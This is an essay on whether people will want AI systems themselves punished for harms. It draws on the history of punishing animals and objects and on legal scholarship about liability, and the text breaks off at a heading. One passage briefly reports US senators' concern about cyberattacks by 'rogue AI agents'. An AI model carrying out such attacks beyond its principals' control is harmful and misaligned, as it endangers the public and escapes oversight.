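# Will societies demand punishment of AI systems? What the history of blaming animals and objects suggests

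## How law has punished animals and objects

In August 1386 an inquest jury in the English port of Boston, Lincolnshire, considered the death of Maynard Fanyeheline, a ten-year-old German boy who lived there. The boy, who had epilepsy, had a seizure on board a ship in the harbour, fell, struck his head on the rocks below and died two days later. The jurors blamed the rocks, which they valued at fourpence. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, points out that they could have named the ship as the cause of death, and its owner might then have lost it.

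The jurors were applying a rule that England kept until 1846. It was a form of object-blame, which means treating an animal or a thing as the culprit for a harm and imposing a sanction on it. Examples survive from ancient Israel, Athens and Rome, from medieval England, and from the courts of France and its neighbours into modern times. They are the longest record of how societies treat culprits that are not human. The subject has become topical again because machines now act with some independence. When an AI system harms someone, people may want the system itself punished, or they may blame its developer (the organisation that trained the model) or its deployer (the organisation that put it to use).

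### The goring ox

Under Exodus 21:28, an ox that gores a man or a woman to death must be stoned and its flesh may not be eaten, but its owner goes free. Under the verses that follow, if the ox had gored before and the owner had been warned but failed to restrain it, he dies too, unless he can ransom his life. If the victim is a slave, the ox's owner pays the slave's master thirty shekels of silver, and the ox still dies. The passage mentions no judge, but Hyde (1916), in *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, thought there must have been one, since somebody had to establish whether the ox had gored before.

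A sanction on something non-human can do at least five jobs:

- express condemnation of what happened;
- satisfy the injured person or the bereaved family;
- remove a danger;
- put pressure on an owner to take more care;
- raise money, as compensation for the victim or as revenue for someone else.

Stoning the ox does all of these except raise money. It marks the killing as an outrage, gives the family a death for a death, ensures that this ox will gore nobody else, and takes a valuable working animal from its owner, which other farmers will notice. The ban on eating the meat helps to separate these effects. If safety had been the only aim, the owner could have been allowed to butcher the ox and sell the beef. Wasting the carcass adds to his loss, sets the animal apart from ordinary livestock, and destroys the one asset that might have been used to pay the family. Compensation was plainly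 not the aim of verse 28, although the thirty shekels for a slave, a few lines later, are purely compensation.

Philosophers and lawyers developed theories of punishment with human offenders in mind, and some fit the ox better than others. Retribution is punishment imposed because people think the offender deserves it, whatever its later effects. It requires an offender capable of deserving punishment, and it is doubtful that an ox is. Deterrence is punishment meant to discourage the offender or others from similar acts. Other oxen learn nothing from a stoning, so any deterrence has to work through owners. Incapacitation means removing an offender's ability to do harm again. It does not depend on the offender's mind, so it applies as well to an ox as to a murderer.

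Satisfying the people who were harmed is closely related to retribution but distinct from it, since a family may take comfort from the death of an animal that deserved no punishment. Compensation is not punishment under any of these theories, just as repaying a debt is not.

### Athens: casting the culprit out

Athens had a separate court for such cases. It met by the Prytaneum, the town hall that housed the city's common hearth. According to Hyde, it dealt with unidentified killers, with stones, beams and pieces of iron that had fallen on someone, and with animals that had caused a death. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* says the judges were the King and the tribe-kings. By this time the King was a magistrate of the democracy who had kept the religious duties of the early monarchs, and the office of tribe-king also survived from the monarchs' era.

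If the court found against an object, the Athenians cast it beyond their borders. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes collected the evidence for this in an 1881 lecture, *Early Forms of Liability*. It includes a speech in which the orator Aeschines mentions the banishing of "stocks and stones and steel, voiceless and mindless things" as an everyday matter. Ancient writers agree that the court also had jurisdiction over animals, but no account of an Athenian animal trial survives.

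The motive was religious. In Hyde's account, Athenians believed that a killing polluted the whole community and would bring plague, drought or another disaster unless somebody or something was punished for it. Homicide judges sat in the open air to avoid sharing a roof with the source of the pollution. Plato's *Laws* sets out a code for an imaginary city that borrows heavily from Athenian practice. If a mule or other animal kills someone, the dead person's relatives prosecute it for murder before rural officials they choose. A convicted animal is killed and thrown over the frontier. If a lifeless object kills someone, the next of kin atones for himself and all his family by appointing the nearest neighbour to judge it. Plato exempts lightning and animals that kill during public games. Under these rules, the owner loses the animal or object but nobody receives money, and the family fulfils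 a sacred duty and the city is purified.

A verdict against a thing could also let a person off. In a model speech by Antiphon, a boy watching javelin practice in a gymnasium dies when a youth's throw hits him, and his father accuses the youth of accidental homicide. As Hyde explains the case, the blame had to lie with the boy, the youth or the javelin, and only a case against the javelin would have gone to the Prytaneum. The statesman Pericles and the philosopher Protagoras once spent a whole day on a similar question. Blaming the javelin would have cleared the youth. Similarly, the owner of the ship in Boston harbour kept his vessel because the blame fell on rocks worth fourpence.

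Two Greek stories, both from the travel writer Pausanias, give different answers to how much it mattered that an object that killed someone should suffer for it. On the island of Thasos, an old enemy of the dead athlete Theagenes used to whip the athlete's bronze statue at night, until it fell on him and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue, and the Thasians convicted it and sank it in the sea. Their crops then failed, and they had to put it back. At Olympia, a small boy fatally cracked his skull on the underside of a bronze ox. The local people wanted to remove the ox and try it, but the oracle told them to leave it in place and purify it, as they would a man who had killed by accident. The second story suggests that the Greeks needed cleansing, and that expulsion was one way among others to get it.

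### Rome: hand it over or pay

Roman law treated damage done by an animal as a private dispute, in which the injured person sued the owner and a judge decided the case. The Twelve Tables, the code of about 450 BC, required the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage either to give the animal to the injured person or to pay for the harm. Historians call this noxal surrender. The same choice applied when a slave or, in early times, a child did the harm.

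Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de Pauperie*, a study of the Roman action for damage by animals, notes that the code lists surrender first and payment second, as an alternative. This order may be a clue to the code's origins. He compares an older law attributed to the Athenian reformer Solon, under which the owner of a dog that had bitten someone delivered it to the victim on a cord and paid nothing. The victim would have had little use for the dog except to take revenge on it. On this reading, the Romans also began with revenge and moved towards compensation. The evidence that they began with revenge is mostly inference, and Klausberger concedes that no Roman source directly shows the law holding an animal itself liable. Holmes was more confident that the owner's liability started as a means of reaching the animal.

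Later jurists reinterpreted surrender as a limit on what an owner could lose. Gaius, writing in the second century AD, thought it unjust for a slave's wickedness to cost the master more than the slave was worth. When a nearly worthless animal did serious harm, this limit protected the owner at the victim's expense.

By the time of Ulpian, in the early third century, Roman jurists did not consider the animal guilty. Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot do wrong in law because it is "deficient in reason" (Justinian, *The Digest or Pandects*, trans. S. P. Scott, 1932). Yet the rules still reflected a time when the animal mattered more than its owner. The plaintiff sued whoever owned the animal on the day of the suit, even if someone else had owned it on the day of the injury. If the animal died before the parties had settled the issue to be tried, the claim lapsed. To surrender the animal validly,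 the owner had to hand it over alive. These rules were poorly suited to making owners careful, since a careless owner could sell the animal and leave the buyer to be sued. Klausberger finds that the jurists partly corrected this by letting the buyer recover from the seller.

The Romans also looked first for a person at fault. If a mule threw its load because the driver had overloaded it, the victim sued the driver for negligence instead of bringing a noxal action. If a horse kicked because somebody had hurt it, the person who hurt it was liable. The animal's owner had to choose between surrendering it and paying for the harm only when no one was at fault, as when a horse kicked a man who was stroking it. These rules did not cover wild animals. Under Roman law, an escaped bear no longer belonged to anyone, so its victim had no owner to sue. The magistrates in charge of the markets partly closed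 that gap with an edict that banned keeping bears, lions and other dangerous animals near a public road and made the keeper pay for injuries.

### England: the deodand

The Boston jurors were naming a deodand, from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God". In English law until 1846, a deodand was an animal or object that an inquest jury found had caused a death. In principle, it had to have been moving to qualify. The owner forfeited it to the Crown or paid its value as set by the jury. The most common deodand was a horse that had thrown or trampled someone, but Butler also lists pigs, dogs, carts, ships, a pot of scalding water and a hen that started a house fire.

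Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, estimates that the custom of the deodand lasted roughly 750 years. Its origins are obscure, but it may have come from an Anglo-Saxon practice of giving the thing that had killed a man to his relatives, as compensation to prevent a revenge killing. If so, the beneficiary later changed. The medieval Crown was supposed to sell the object and give the money to the poor through an official called the almoner, for the good of souls and to turn aside God's anger. Some great lords, including the bishop of Ely, claimed the right to collect deodands in their own territories.

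The rule set nothing aside for the dead person's family, who could even lose their own property under it. Butler retells a miracle story about a couple whose oxcart crushed their son. Afraid of losing the cart and the oxen, they hid the boy's body in bed and prayed to a saint, who brought him back to life.

### The Continent: animals in court

Animal trials were formal proceedings of two kinds. Secular courts tried individual domestic animals, most often for killing a person, and usually executed those they found guilty. They sometimes charged the owner as well. Church courts tried pests that were destroying crops. The Science History Institute's *Kangaroo and Pig and Monkey and Dog and Donkey Courts* attributes this split to who controlled the animals, since humans had authority over pigs and cows but only God had authority over locusts, rats and weevils.

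Hyde dates the first prosecutions to the ninth century. The earliest known records are from the mid-thirteenth century, according to a survey by the legal scholar Jen Girgen, as summarised in Talmudology's *Berachot 27*.

In the church proceedings, an officer went to the places the creatures frequented and read a summons aloud. After three summonses the court could give judgment by default. It then set a deadline for the pests to leave, and if they stayed, a churchman pronounced a solemn curse on them. The animals had a lawyer throughout. In 1545 the winegrowers of St Julien, in south-eastern France, brought a complaint against the weevils in their vineyards, and two advocates appeared for the insects. The following year the authorities recommended public prayers and processions, and the weevils went away. When they returned in 1587, the case began again with new advocates because the previous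 ones had died. The authorities eventually offered the weevils permanent use of a piece of land outside the village, although the weevils' counsel objected.

Historians have long disputed what these courts thought they were doing, but the form of the proceedings shows the essential difference between an animal trial and a deodand. In an animal trial, the animal was a defendant. In 1386, the year of the Boston inquest, a court in the Norman town of Falaise tried a sow for killing a child, found her guilty and had her executed. The Boston jury was inquiring into how a boy had died, and it named the rocks as the cause and set a value on them. Nobody charged the rocks, summoned them or spoke in their defence, and the same was true of every horse and cart that an English jury declared deodand. The practical results also differed. The owner of a horse declared deodand usually paid its assessed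 value and kept it, because royal officials found money easier to collect than livestock, while the owner of a condemned pig lost the animal.

| Practice | Who decided | What happened to the animal or object | Who bore the cost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ox of Exodus | Probably judges; the text names none | Death by stoning; no one could eat the flesh | The owner, who also risked his life if he had ignored a warning | The master of a dead slave, who received thirty shekels; where a warned owner paid a ransom, its recipient, whom the text does not name |
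| Athenian trials | The King and the tribe-kings | Expulsion beyond the borders | The owner | The city and the victim's kin, freed from pollution |
| Noxal surrender | A judge in a private suit | Transfer to the injured party, unless the owner paid | The current owner | The injured party |
| Deodand | An inquest jury | Forfeiture, or more often payment of its value | The owner | The Crown or a privileged lord; in principle, the poor |
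| Secular animal trial | A criminal court | Usually death | The owner | No fixed beneficiary |
| Church proceeding against pests | A church court | An order to leave, then a curse | The community that brought the case | The growers, if the pests left |

Each practice served some of these purposes but not others. Roman jurists stopped condemning the animal but kept the compensation. The deodand raised revenue but left most dangers in place, since a horse that had trampled a man went back to its stable once the owner had paid. The court at Falaise publicly condemned and killed a dangerous animal, but the execution itself compensated nobody.

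An AI system, meaning a trained model together with the software through which it acts, would be a stranger defendant than any of these. It has a developer and a deployer, much as the ox had an owner, and people can shut it down. But the same model may run as many copies, so stopping one can leave the rest running. It has no body to stone or throw across a border, and it owns nothing to hand over. Punishing an ox, a javelin or a cart could serve to express condemnation, satisfy the injured, keep people safe, put pressure on an owner or raise money. Which of these purposes could punishing an AI system serve?

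## The view that people will want the AI itself punished

People who expect a demand for the punishment of AI systems are thinking mainly of the first two of these purposes, expressing condemnation and satisfying the injured. They think that someone hurt by a machine will want the machine punished before any calculation about safety or money. The best-known argument in this area, from John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), is more guarded.

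### The retribution gap

Danaher separates compensation from punishment. Someone injured by a machine may struggle to win damages, because courts often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and a system that learns from data can behave in ways its makers did not expect. Legislators can fix this by making companies pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund, but neither measure helps a person who wants to see a wrongdoer punished.

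His argument concerns machines with a good deal of autonomy, by which he means how much they can do, and in how many settings, without human control. A landmine has very little, since all it can do is explode when someone treads on it. A self-driving car has much more. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control has none, and if it kills the wrong person, people can blame the pilot. For the more autonomous machines, the argument runs as follows:

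1. When something causes a serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment, either the thing itself or someone responsible for it.
2. As machines take over more activities, they will cause more such harms.
3. People will therefore look for culprits among machines and their makers.
4. In many of these cases, neither the machine nor its makers will deserve punishment.
5. People will then want to punish a deserving culprit when there is none. This mismatch is the retribution gap.

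Desert has a fairly strict meaning here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice*, retributivists hold that a punishment must be proportionate to the wrong and that nobody may intentionally punish the innocent.

Danaher bases the claim that people seek culprits on general findings in psychology. People readily see an agent behind events that nobody intended. In experiments, they give up their own money to punish those who break a group's rules. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that even people who say they favour deterrence tend in practice to set penalties according to how much the offender is to blame. Nearly all of this work is about punishing humans, so it doesn't show whether people would accept software as a culprit. Later experiments have tested that directly.

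The forecast that machines will cause more harm could be right even if they are not especially dangerous. A self-driving car may crash less often than a human driver, but self-driving cars will cause more deaths as they become more common. In the past, careless drivers would have caused some of those deaths.

Danaher's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody will deserve punishment. He applies the ordinary tests of criminal blame to the machine. An offender must have intended the harm, or been reckless or grossly negligent about it, and each of these requires a mind that can understand what it is doing. He doubted that machines would have one, and his examples were chess programs and face-recognition software, which work without anything resembling human beliefs or intentions. Those examples are now dated, because chatbots describe their plans and reasons in plain language. Whether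 or not chatbots have real intentions, a jury would find it much easier to attribute intentions to them than to a chess program.

The makers may have been unable to foresee what the system would learn to do. Large teams also build these systems, so the blame for a death may be divided among perhaps several hundred people who were each only slightly careless. Legislators could declare it reckless to release any autonomous machine. Danaher thinks this would be unfair, and notes that nobody treats the makers of other useful but risky devices this way.

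He thinks people will blame someone even if no one deserves punishment, and will feel dissatisfied afterwards. He suspects they will blame manufacturers and programmers more often than the machine. He points out that penalties on banks after the 2008 financial crisis did not satisfy the public, which wanted individual bankers to suffer. His argument therefore only partly supports the prediction that people will want the AI itself punished.

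Danaher considers whether attacking the machine might be enough. In the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If people did the same to robots and felt better for it, their wish to punish would be satisfied. Danaher answers that people blame robots more readily when they look human, and manufacturers have no reason to give a human shape to cars or military drones, which may do the most harm. A sincere retributivist would in any case regard the thrashing as self-deception.

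### Satisfaction from the apparent cause

In *Revenge against Robots*, the law professor Christina Mulligan (2018) makes a more direct case for punishing the machine. She imagines a society where a driver hits a pedestrian and a generous public fund promptly pays all the pedestrian's losses. The driver walks away and may never think about the accident again. Many people in the pedestrian's place would find this galling, however large the payment. In her terms, they lack satisfaction, a restored sense of their standing in relation to the person who wronged them. She uses "revenge" to mean a way of giving the victim satisfaction.

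She then imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience. One such robot starts breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes, while the others work normally, and its programmers cannot explain why. Mulligan thinks that saying the programmers caused the damage would strain the meaning of "caused". In her view, the robot caused it, much as a dog causes a bite. A court can still make the manufacturer pay, but she argues that victims cannot simply choose to take satisfaction from a source other than "the apparent cause of their suffering".

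This argument works even if the robot doesn't deserve punishment, so it avoids the central difficulty of the retribution gap. Mulligan reasons that a robot is either as blameworthy as a human or like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any particular treatment. In her view, its moral status gives no reason to spare it in either case, and whether to punish it should depend on what helps the people it has hurt. She leaves aside any future machine complex enough to have rights.

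The psychology Mulligan cites gives her mixed support. One group of researchers found that people expect relief from taking revenge, but it can keep them brooding on the offence. Another found that revenge satisfies when the offender suffers and understands why. A robot may be unable to show that understanding in a way that means anything to a victim. Mulligan therefore wants a court or other public authority to recognise the wrong formally. But if victims' satisfaction comes mainly from public recognition, a judgment against the manufacturer might satisfy them equally well.

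Her example of the gardening robot also suits her argument because only one robot misbehaves. She accepts that when many similar devices make the same error, people may reasonably blame the developer. Copies of a software model tend to have the same faults, so her argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a robot with its own history.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, consider whether people will want to punish software that has no body. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to a harm leaves the victims and the public unsatisfied. Unlike the retribution gap, it can arise even when a court punishes someone who fully deserves it. A victim's family might want action against the AI but see only a developer convicted. Or a court might order the AI deleted, but the family might not see this as punishment, because people do not generally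 think that switching a machine off harms it.

Ungless and colleagues present the satisfaction gap as a possibility that researchers should investigate. They found very little work on which punishments of AI the public would accept. They also ask who "the accused" is when a system runs in many places at once or exists in several versions, a question courts did not face with a sow or a cart.

### What punishing software could mean

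Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment. Under this definition, punishment is pain or another consequence normally considered unpleasant that a legal authority imposes on an actual or supposed offender for breaking a legal rule. They assume that software feels nothing, but they note that Hart's wording does not require the offender to mind the consequence. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, wanted a prison sentence, but it was still a punishment.

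It is less clear that software has any interests that punishment could harm. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that living things, including plants, can do well or badly according to the functions that are part of their way of life, and an AI system has functions too. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that only things with at least rudimentary awareness can have interests. If he was right and software has no awareness, a court could not really punish an AI system, even if it convicted one.

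Suppose a company trains a model and licenses it to a chain of pharmacies, where thousands of copies check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. One copy passes a lethal combination, a busy pharmacist approves it, and the patient dies. Banks and law firms run thousands more copies for other work. All the copies share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The copy that checked the fatal prescription stopped running within seconds. A court that wanted to act against the AI would have to act against the weights or their use in the pharmacies.

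Deleting the weights comes closest to an execution, and Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, call destroying a machine the "robot death penalty". Deletion would be the strongest condemnation of the death and would end the danger from this model everywhere. The developer would lose a valuable asset, and other developers would notice. Like the stoning of the ox, deletion would raise no money. Whether it would satisfy the family depends on whether they saw it as a loss to anyone they blamed. Banks and law firms that had nothing to do with the death would also lose software that relied on the model. If the developer had published the weights, or a thief had copied them, no court could recall every copy.

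If the court only withdrew the model from the pharmacies, this would resemble the Athenian practice of casting a guilty object over the border. The danger would end at that chain, but a rival could install the same model the next day. The pharmacy company, as deployer, would face most of the pressure, while the developer would lose one contract. The family might take some comfort in knowing that the model would never check another prescription there. But withdrawal would raise no money, and it would not clearly express condemnation, because companies often drop products for commercial reasons.

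Retraining would alter the weights so that the model caught the combination it had missed. If this worked and the developer replaced every copy, it would remove the danger from all of them and leave the banks with working software. Mulligan similarly suggests that if a robot is too valuable to confiscate, someone could review its code, or erase some of its memory and make it relearn how to behave. But retraining looks like repair. Developers already penalise models in training by lowering a score when they respond badly, and few people would see that as condemnation. A public court order might give retraining more meaning, and the expense would put some pressure on the developer, but it would pay the family nothing. Judges might also find the order hard to frame, since, as Lemley and Casey observe, ordering a robot to abstain from a certain behaviour is often not simple.

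A fine would raise money for the family or the state, but the model owns nothing, so somebody else would have to pay. Legislators could require each AI system to have its own reserve of capital, but a person or company would have to fund it. The effect would be much like that of a deodand when a horse's owner paid its value and kept the animal. A large fine would put pressure on the company and express some condemnation, but the model would go on checking prescriptions, and a family that wanted action against the AI would instead receive a payment from a business.

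Mulligan thinks that noxal surrender, in which the owner hands over the thing that caused the harm, might satisfy victims best, because they could use the robot or smash it with a baseball bat. This remedy works poorly for software, because the developer could give a victim's family a copy of the model's weights and lose almost nothing. If the developer had to surrender every copy, the family might receive an asset worth far more than any court would award for one death.

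### Proposals to convict AI systems

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued since 2010 that courts could treat an AI system much like any other defendant. A crime typically has an external element, such as a prohibited act, and an internal one, such as knowledge or intention. Abbott and Sarch report his view that any entity that meets all the requirements of an offence, "human, corporate or AI", may be criminally liable. He cites corporations as a precedent, since courts convict them although they have no minds of their own. He also adapts human sentences to AI, replacing capital punishment with deletion and having the AI work for the public good as community service. Ungless and colleagues note that other legal scholars have criticised these adaptations as poorly thought out.

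Another legal scholar, Ying Hu, made a narrower proposal in 2019. Hu would consider criminal liability only for robots that make significant moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans, and may act without immediate human supervision.

Abbott and Sarch take such proposals seriously but reject them. They open with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online market as part of an art project. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. The police later returned everything except the Ecstasy. There were obvious people to question in that case, but Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a system does something that would be criminal if a person did it and no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

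Abbott and Sarch give the example of a program that buys class materials for new students at Harvard. Its programmers take reasonable care, but after learning from students' online discussions of engineering projects, the program orders radioactive material, and students die. They expect such cases to be unusual because they think almost all AI crimes will be traceable to a person's conduct. The pharmacy death would be such a case only if the developer, the chain and the pharmacist had all behaved well enough to avoid criminal blame. If such cases are rare, the retribution gap will be smaller than Danaher feared.

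Abbott and Sarch argue that whether punishing an AI system could be justified depends on what good it would do, whether it would be unjust, and whether something else would work better. They doubt that punishing one system would deter others, because nobody had designed AI systems to respond to criminal penalties. A developer could perhaps build a system that adjusted its behaviour after a conviction, but making the system law-abiding from the start would probably be more effective. Punishment could still deter developers, owners and users, who stand to lose money, and assure victims that the state takes their injuries seriously.

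On the question of injustice, they argue that a harsh sentence cannot be unfair to a system without feelings or interests. The requirement of a guilty mind troubles them more, and they consider three ways round it:

- Courts could attribute a human's guilty mind to the system, as they attribute an employee's to a corporation. In a Hard AI Crime, though, there may be no guilty human.
- Legislators could create offences for AI that require no guilty mind. Convictions would then carry less of the condemnation that was supposed to justify them.
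- Courts could infer something like intention from the way a system works and behaves. The authors call this the most speculative option.

Abbott and Sarch also see drawbacks. To stand trial, an AI system would have to be a legal person, able to hold rights and duties, own assets and face lawsuits, as humans and organisations now can. They say that the law could give AI systems duties without rights, but they fear that rights would follow, as they did for American corporations. Trials might also lead people to think AI systems understand more than they do. And if the public is wrong to demand that an AI system be punished, a court that punishes it also does something morally wrong, even if doing so is prudent.

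They prefer to name a Responsible Person, either a human or a company, for each system. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner, or failing that the developer, then the user. The Responsible Person would have legal duties of supervision and would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly breaching them. They have serious reservations about convicting someone who has done nothing wrong. Civil liability could cover victims' losses, as could an insurance fund like the one that compensates Americans injured by vaccines.

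Danaher had already considered a related idea, that senior managers should answer for autonomous machines as military commanders answer for their troops. He discusses Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Yamashita's communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know what the troops were doing. Under a rule that strict, there is always someone to punish, even when that person does not deserve it.

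Abbott and Sarch say that convicting the Responsible Person would achieve much of the expressive benefit of convicting the AI. They do not test this claim, and Mulligan's argument gives a reason to doubt it. If she is right, the patient's family could watch an executive go to prison and still feel that nothing had happened to the thing that killed their relative. If the Responsible Person had met every duty, the court would have nobody to convict, and the retribution gap would reappear.

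### Does the gap matter?

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people will feel the urge to punish, but denies that it justifies punishment when nobody is to blame. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's argument that anger at wrongdoers evolved because it had useful effects, such as deterring them. Yet angry people feel that punishment is right in itself. If evolution produced this feeling because of its effects, the feeling is poor evidence that punishment has any value apart from those effects. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should take responsibility for these intuitions and control them, as they can to some extent control implicit biases.

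This argument is about how people ought to behave. It does not predict what a bereaved family will want, though it might help a judge decide whether to grant the family's request. Mulligan raises a similar objection to her own view, noting that some therapists teach patients to adjust emotional reactions that do not fit the facts. She answers that policy should follow whatever turns out to help people. Neither writer settles whether it is easier to talk victims out of wanting a machine punished or to punish the machine.

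Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that a gap matters politically only if it destabilises institutions. Danaher describes one way this could happen, drawing on the legal scholar Paul Robinson, who holds that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment, lose trust in courts that ignore them, and may resort to vigilante justice. Robinson's critics reply that these intuitions differ between communities and can change. Danaher adds that if they can change, harm by machines may give opponents of retribution a chance to win people over.

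There is a little evidence of vigilantism. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, in what Kraaijeveld calls apparent retaliation. These attacks were far from a threat to the courts, and they don't show whether the attackers were angry with the vans or with the company that owned them.

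Sven Nyholm has argued that autonomous cars do not act independently of the humans around them. In *The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019), De Jong replies that Nyholm may be right but still sees reason to worry, because investigators can identify all the key humans and remain unsure how to divide responsibility among them.

*Retribution gaps beyond AI*, an undated talk abstract by a researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich, proposes that people want retribution when they can trace a harm to human activity, and rejects autonomy as the explanation. It suggests that natural disasters linked to climate change may therefore provoke the same wish. If the proposal is right, people who seem to want an AI system punished may really be angry with the humans behind it.

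## The view that the demand will fall on companies and people

On the rival view, people harmed by AI systems will mainly blame the companies and people behind them. They may curse a chatbot as they would curse a car that broke down, but when they talk to a lawyer or write to a legislator, they will ask who built it and who deployed it. Supporters can point to a long period of legal history in which owners gradually replaced animals and objects as the target.

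### From the guilty thing to the owner

The best-known version of this history is Holmes's lecture *Early Forms of Liability*, which opens *The Common Law* (1881). It traces the owner's liability to revenge. Holmes thought that the injured person or the family at first took vengeance on the ox, slave or tree that had done the harm. Later, an owner who wanted to keep his ox could offer money to "buy the vengeance off". Paying became the custom, and in time the law held the owner personally liable.

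Holmes dated the change in Rome to the centuries after the Twelve Tables. The Aquilian law, about two hundred years later, widened the right to compensation, and masters became personally liable for some wrongs that their slaves committed with their knowledge. Later, shipowners and innkeepers became liable for wrongs committed by the people who worked for them, including free employees, whom the victim could also sue. Holmes saw this as the origin of the modern rule that an employer pays when a delivery driver runs someone over.

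He found a similar progression further north. Under the Salic law of the Franks, the owner of an animal that killed a man paid half the compensation for the death and handed over the animal in place of the other half. An English judge said in 1333 that a man whose dog had killed a neighbour's sheep could defeat the claim by promptly offering the neighbour the dog.

Holmes was especially interested in rules that outlast their reasons, and his best example is the liability of ships. Suppose the crew of a leased ship carelessly rams another ship. The owner had no control over the crew and owes nothing personally, but a maritime court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage. Chief Justice John Marshall described the forfeiture of a ship as a proceeding "for an offence committed by the vessel", though he knew that ships are not alive. Holmes thought that saying the ship must pay was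 "a dramatic way of saying that somebody's property was to be sold". He also saw a practical reason for the rule's survival, since a foreign owner may be out of reach while the ship is in harbour.

A court could treat an AI system as Marshall treated the ship, naming the software as the wrongdoer but taking the money from a company. So a judgment condemning an AI would not prove that anyone wanted to punish it.

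Later historians give reasons to doubt parts of Holmes's sequence, including Klausberger's caution about the Roman evidence and Hyde's account of pollution at Athens. Holmes admitted that revenge did not fully explain what happened there.

The dates also fit Holmes's sequence poorly. A Kentish law of about 680 already required the master of a slave who had killed a freeman to pay a hundred shillings as well as give up the slave. Two centuries later, King Alfred's laws gave a tree that had killed a man to the dead man's family. Holmes said that Alfred "seems to have gone back to more primitive notions", but ordering the evidence by how primitive it looks assumes the sequence he was trying to prove. He also cited a report that the Kuki people of southern Asia chopped a tree to chips if someone died falling from it, but a nineteenth-century custom is weak evidence about the ancient Mediterranean.

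Holmes mentions another possible origin, in which the injured party seized the animal as security until somebody paid. He rejects it because the earliest examples, such as stoning an ox, look like vengeance, and killing the animal would destroy the security. If he was wrong, people wanted the owner's money from the beginning, and the history supports the prediction that the demand will fall on companies and people even more strongly than it does on his account.

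His argument is about legal rules, and he did not think the feelings behind them had disappeared. He observed that even a civilised man will kick a door that pinches his finger. The law may hold the owner liable while people are still angry at the object itself.

### Why a company is the easier target

AI systems are not legal persons, so anyone who wants money for an injury has to find a human or an organisation to sue.

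In the earlier example of the patient who died because a pharmacy chain's software passed a lethal drug combination, the developer and the pharmacy chain have money and reputations to protect, but the model has neither. A court can order the companies to pay, a regulator can inspect them and demand reports for years afterwards, and journalists can name their executives in headlines. Any of these might lead someone to change how the software works or how pharmacists use it.

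A case from California shows the advantage. In November 2026, after videos of traffic violations by Waymo's driverless cars had spread online, the state's motor vehicle agency ordered the cars off its freeways. Waymo then pulled its cars from highways in its other markets, as Lansing (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*. The order somewhat resembles an Athenian banishment, but the agency addressed it to a company. Waymo had business elsewhere to protect, and it took a precaution there that California had no power to require.

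Even if a victim first blames the chatbot, the complaint will probably name a company by the time it reaches a court or legislature. A lawyer who takes a share of the damages looks for a defendant with money, and a legislator looks for somebody to regulate. In autumn 2026 several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Lawsuits and bills are therefore a biased record of what people want. They leave out demands that no institution could act on.

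Danaher thought that makers would often escape blame because they could not have foreseen what their systems would do. But Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that juries may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. This is a forecast, but it is easy to imagine jurors reasoning that a company should not have released a product whose behaviour it could not predict.

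### Condemning a company

Compensation alone would not give a bereaved family the condemnation that Danaher and Mulligan think people want. But criminal courts already condemn something that is not human whenever they convict a company.

The rules differ between countries. In the United States, a company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts attribute the employee's guilty mind to the company. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1909, in a case about illegal rebates by a railway.

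Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 goes further, because prosecutors do not have to find one seriously guilty employee. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it. Failings by senior management must have played a substantial part. The court can impose an unlimited fine, order the organisation to correct the fault, and make it publicise its conviction. The Act partly addresses Danaher's worry about several hundred employees each being only slightly careless, since a jury can consider their failings together.

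A company's conviction can be quite similar to a person's. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment had started. The judge read out the names of the dead, and the chief executive answered "guilty" each time. The fine was about $3.5 million, trivial for a company of that size, and prosecutors charged no individual.

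The hearing condemned the company about as publicly as any court could. But such a conviction may not satisfy people, and Danaher's example of the banks after 2008 suggests that many want to see an individual suffer. A conviction also requires a failing by somebody. Under both the American and the British rule, the developer of the pharmacy software would not be guilty if it had tested the software thoroughly and could not have known about the fault.

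Hallevy's comparison between corporations and AI systems is weaker in practice. Unlike a company, an AI system has no assets to lose and no managers who can read a judgment and change what it does, unless somebody provides them.

### Legal personhood as a shield

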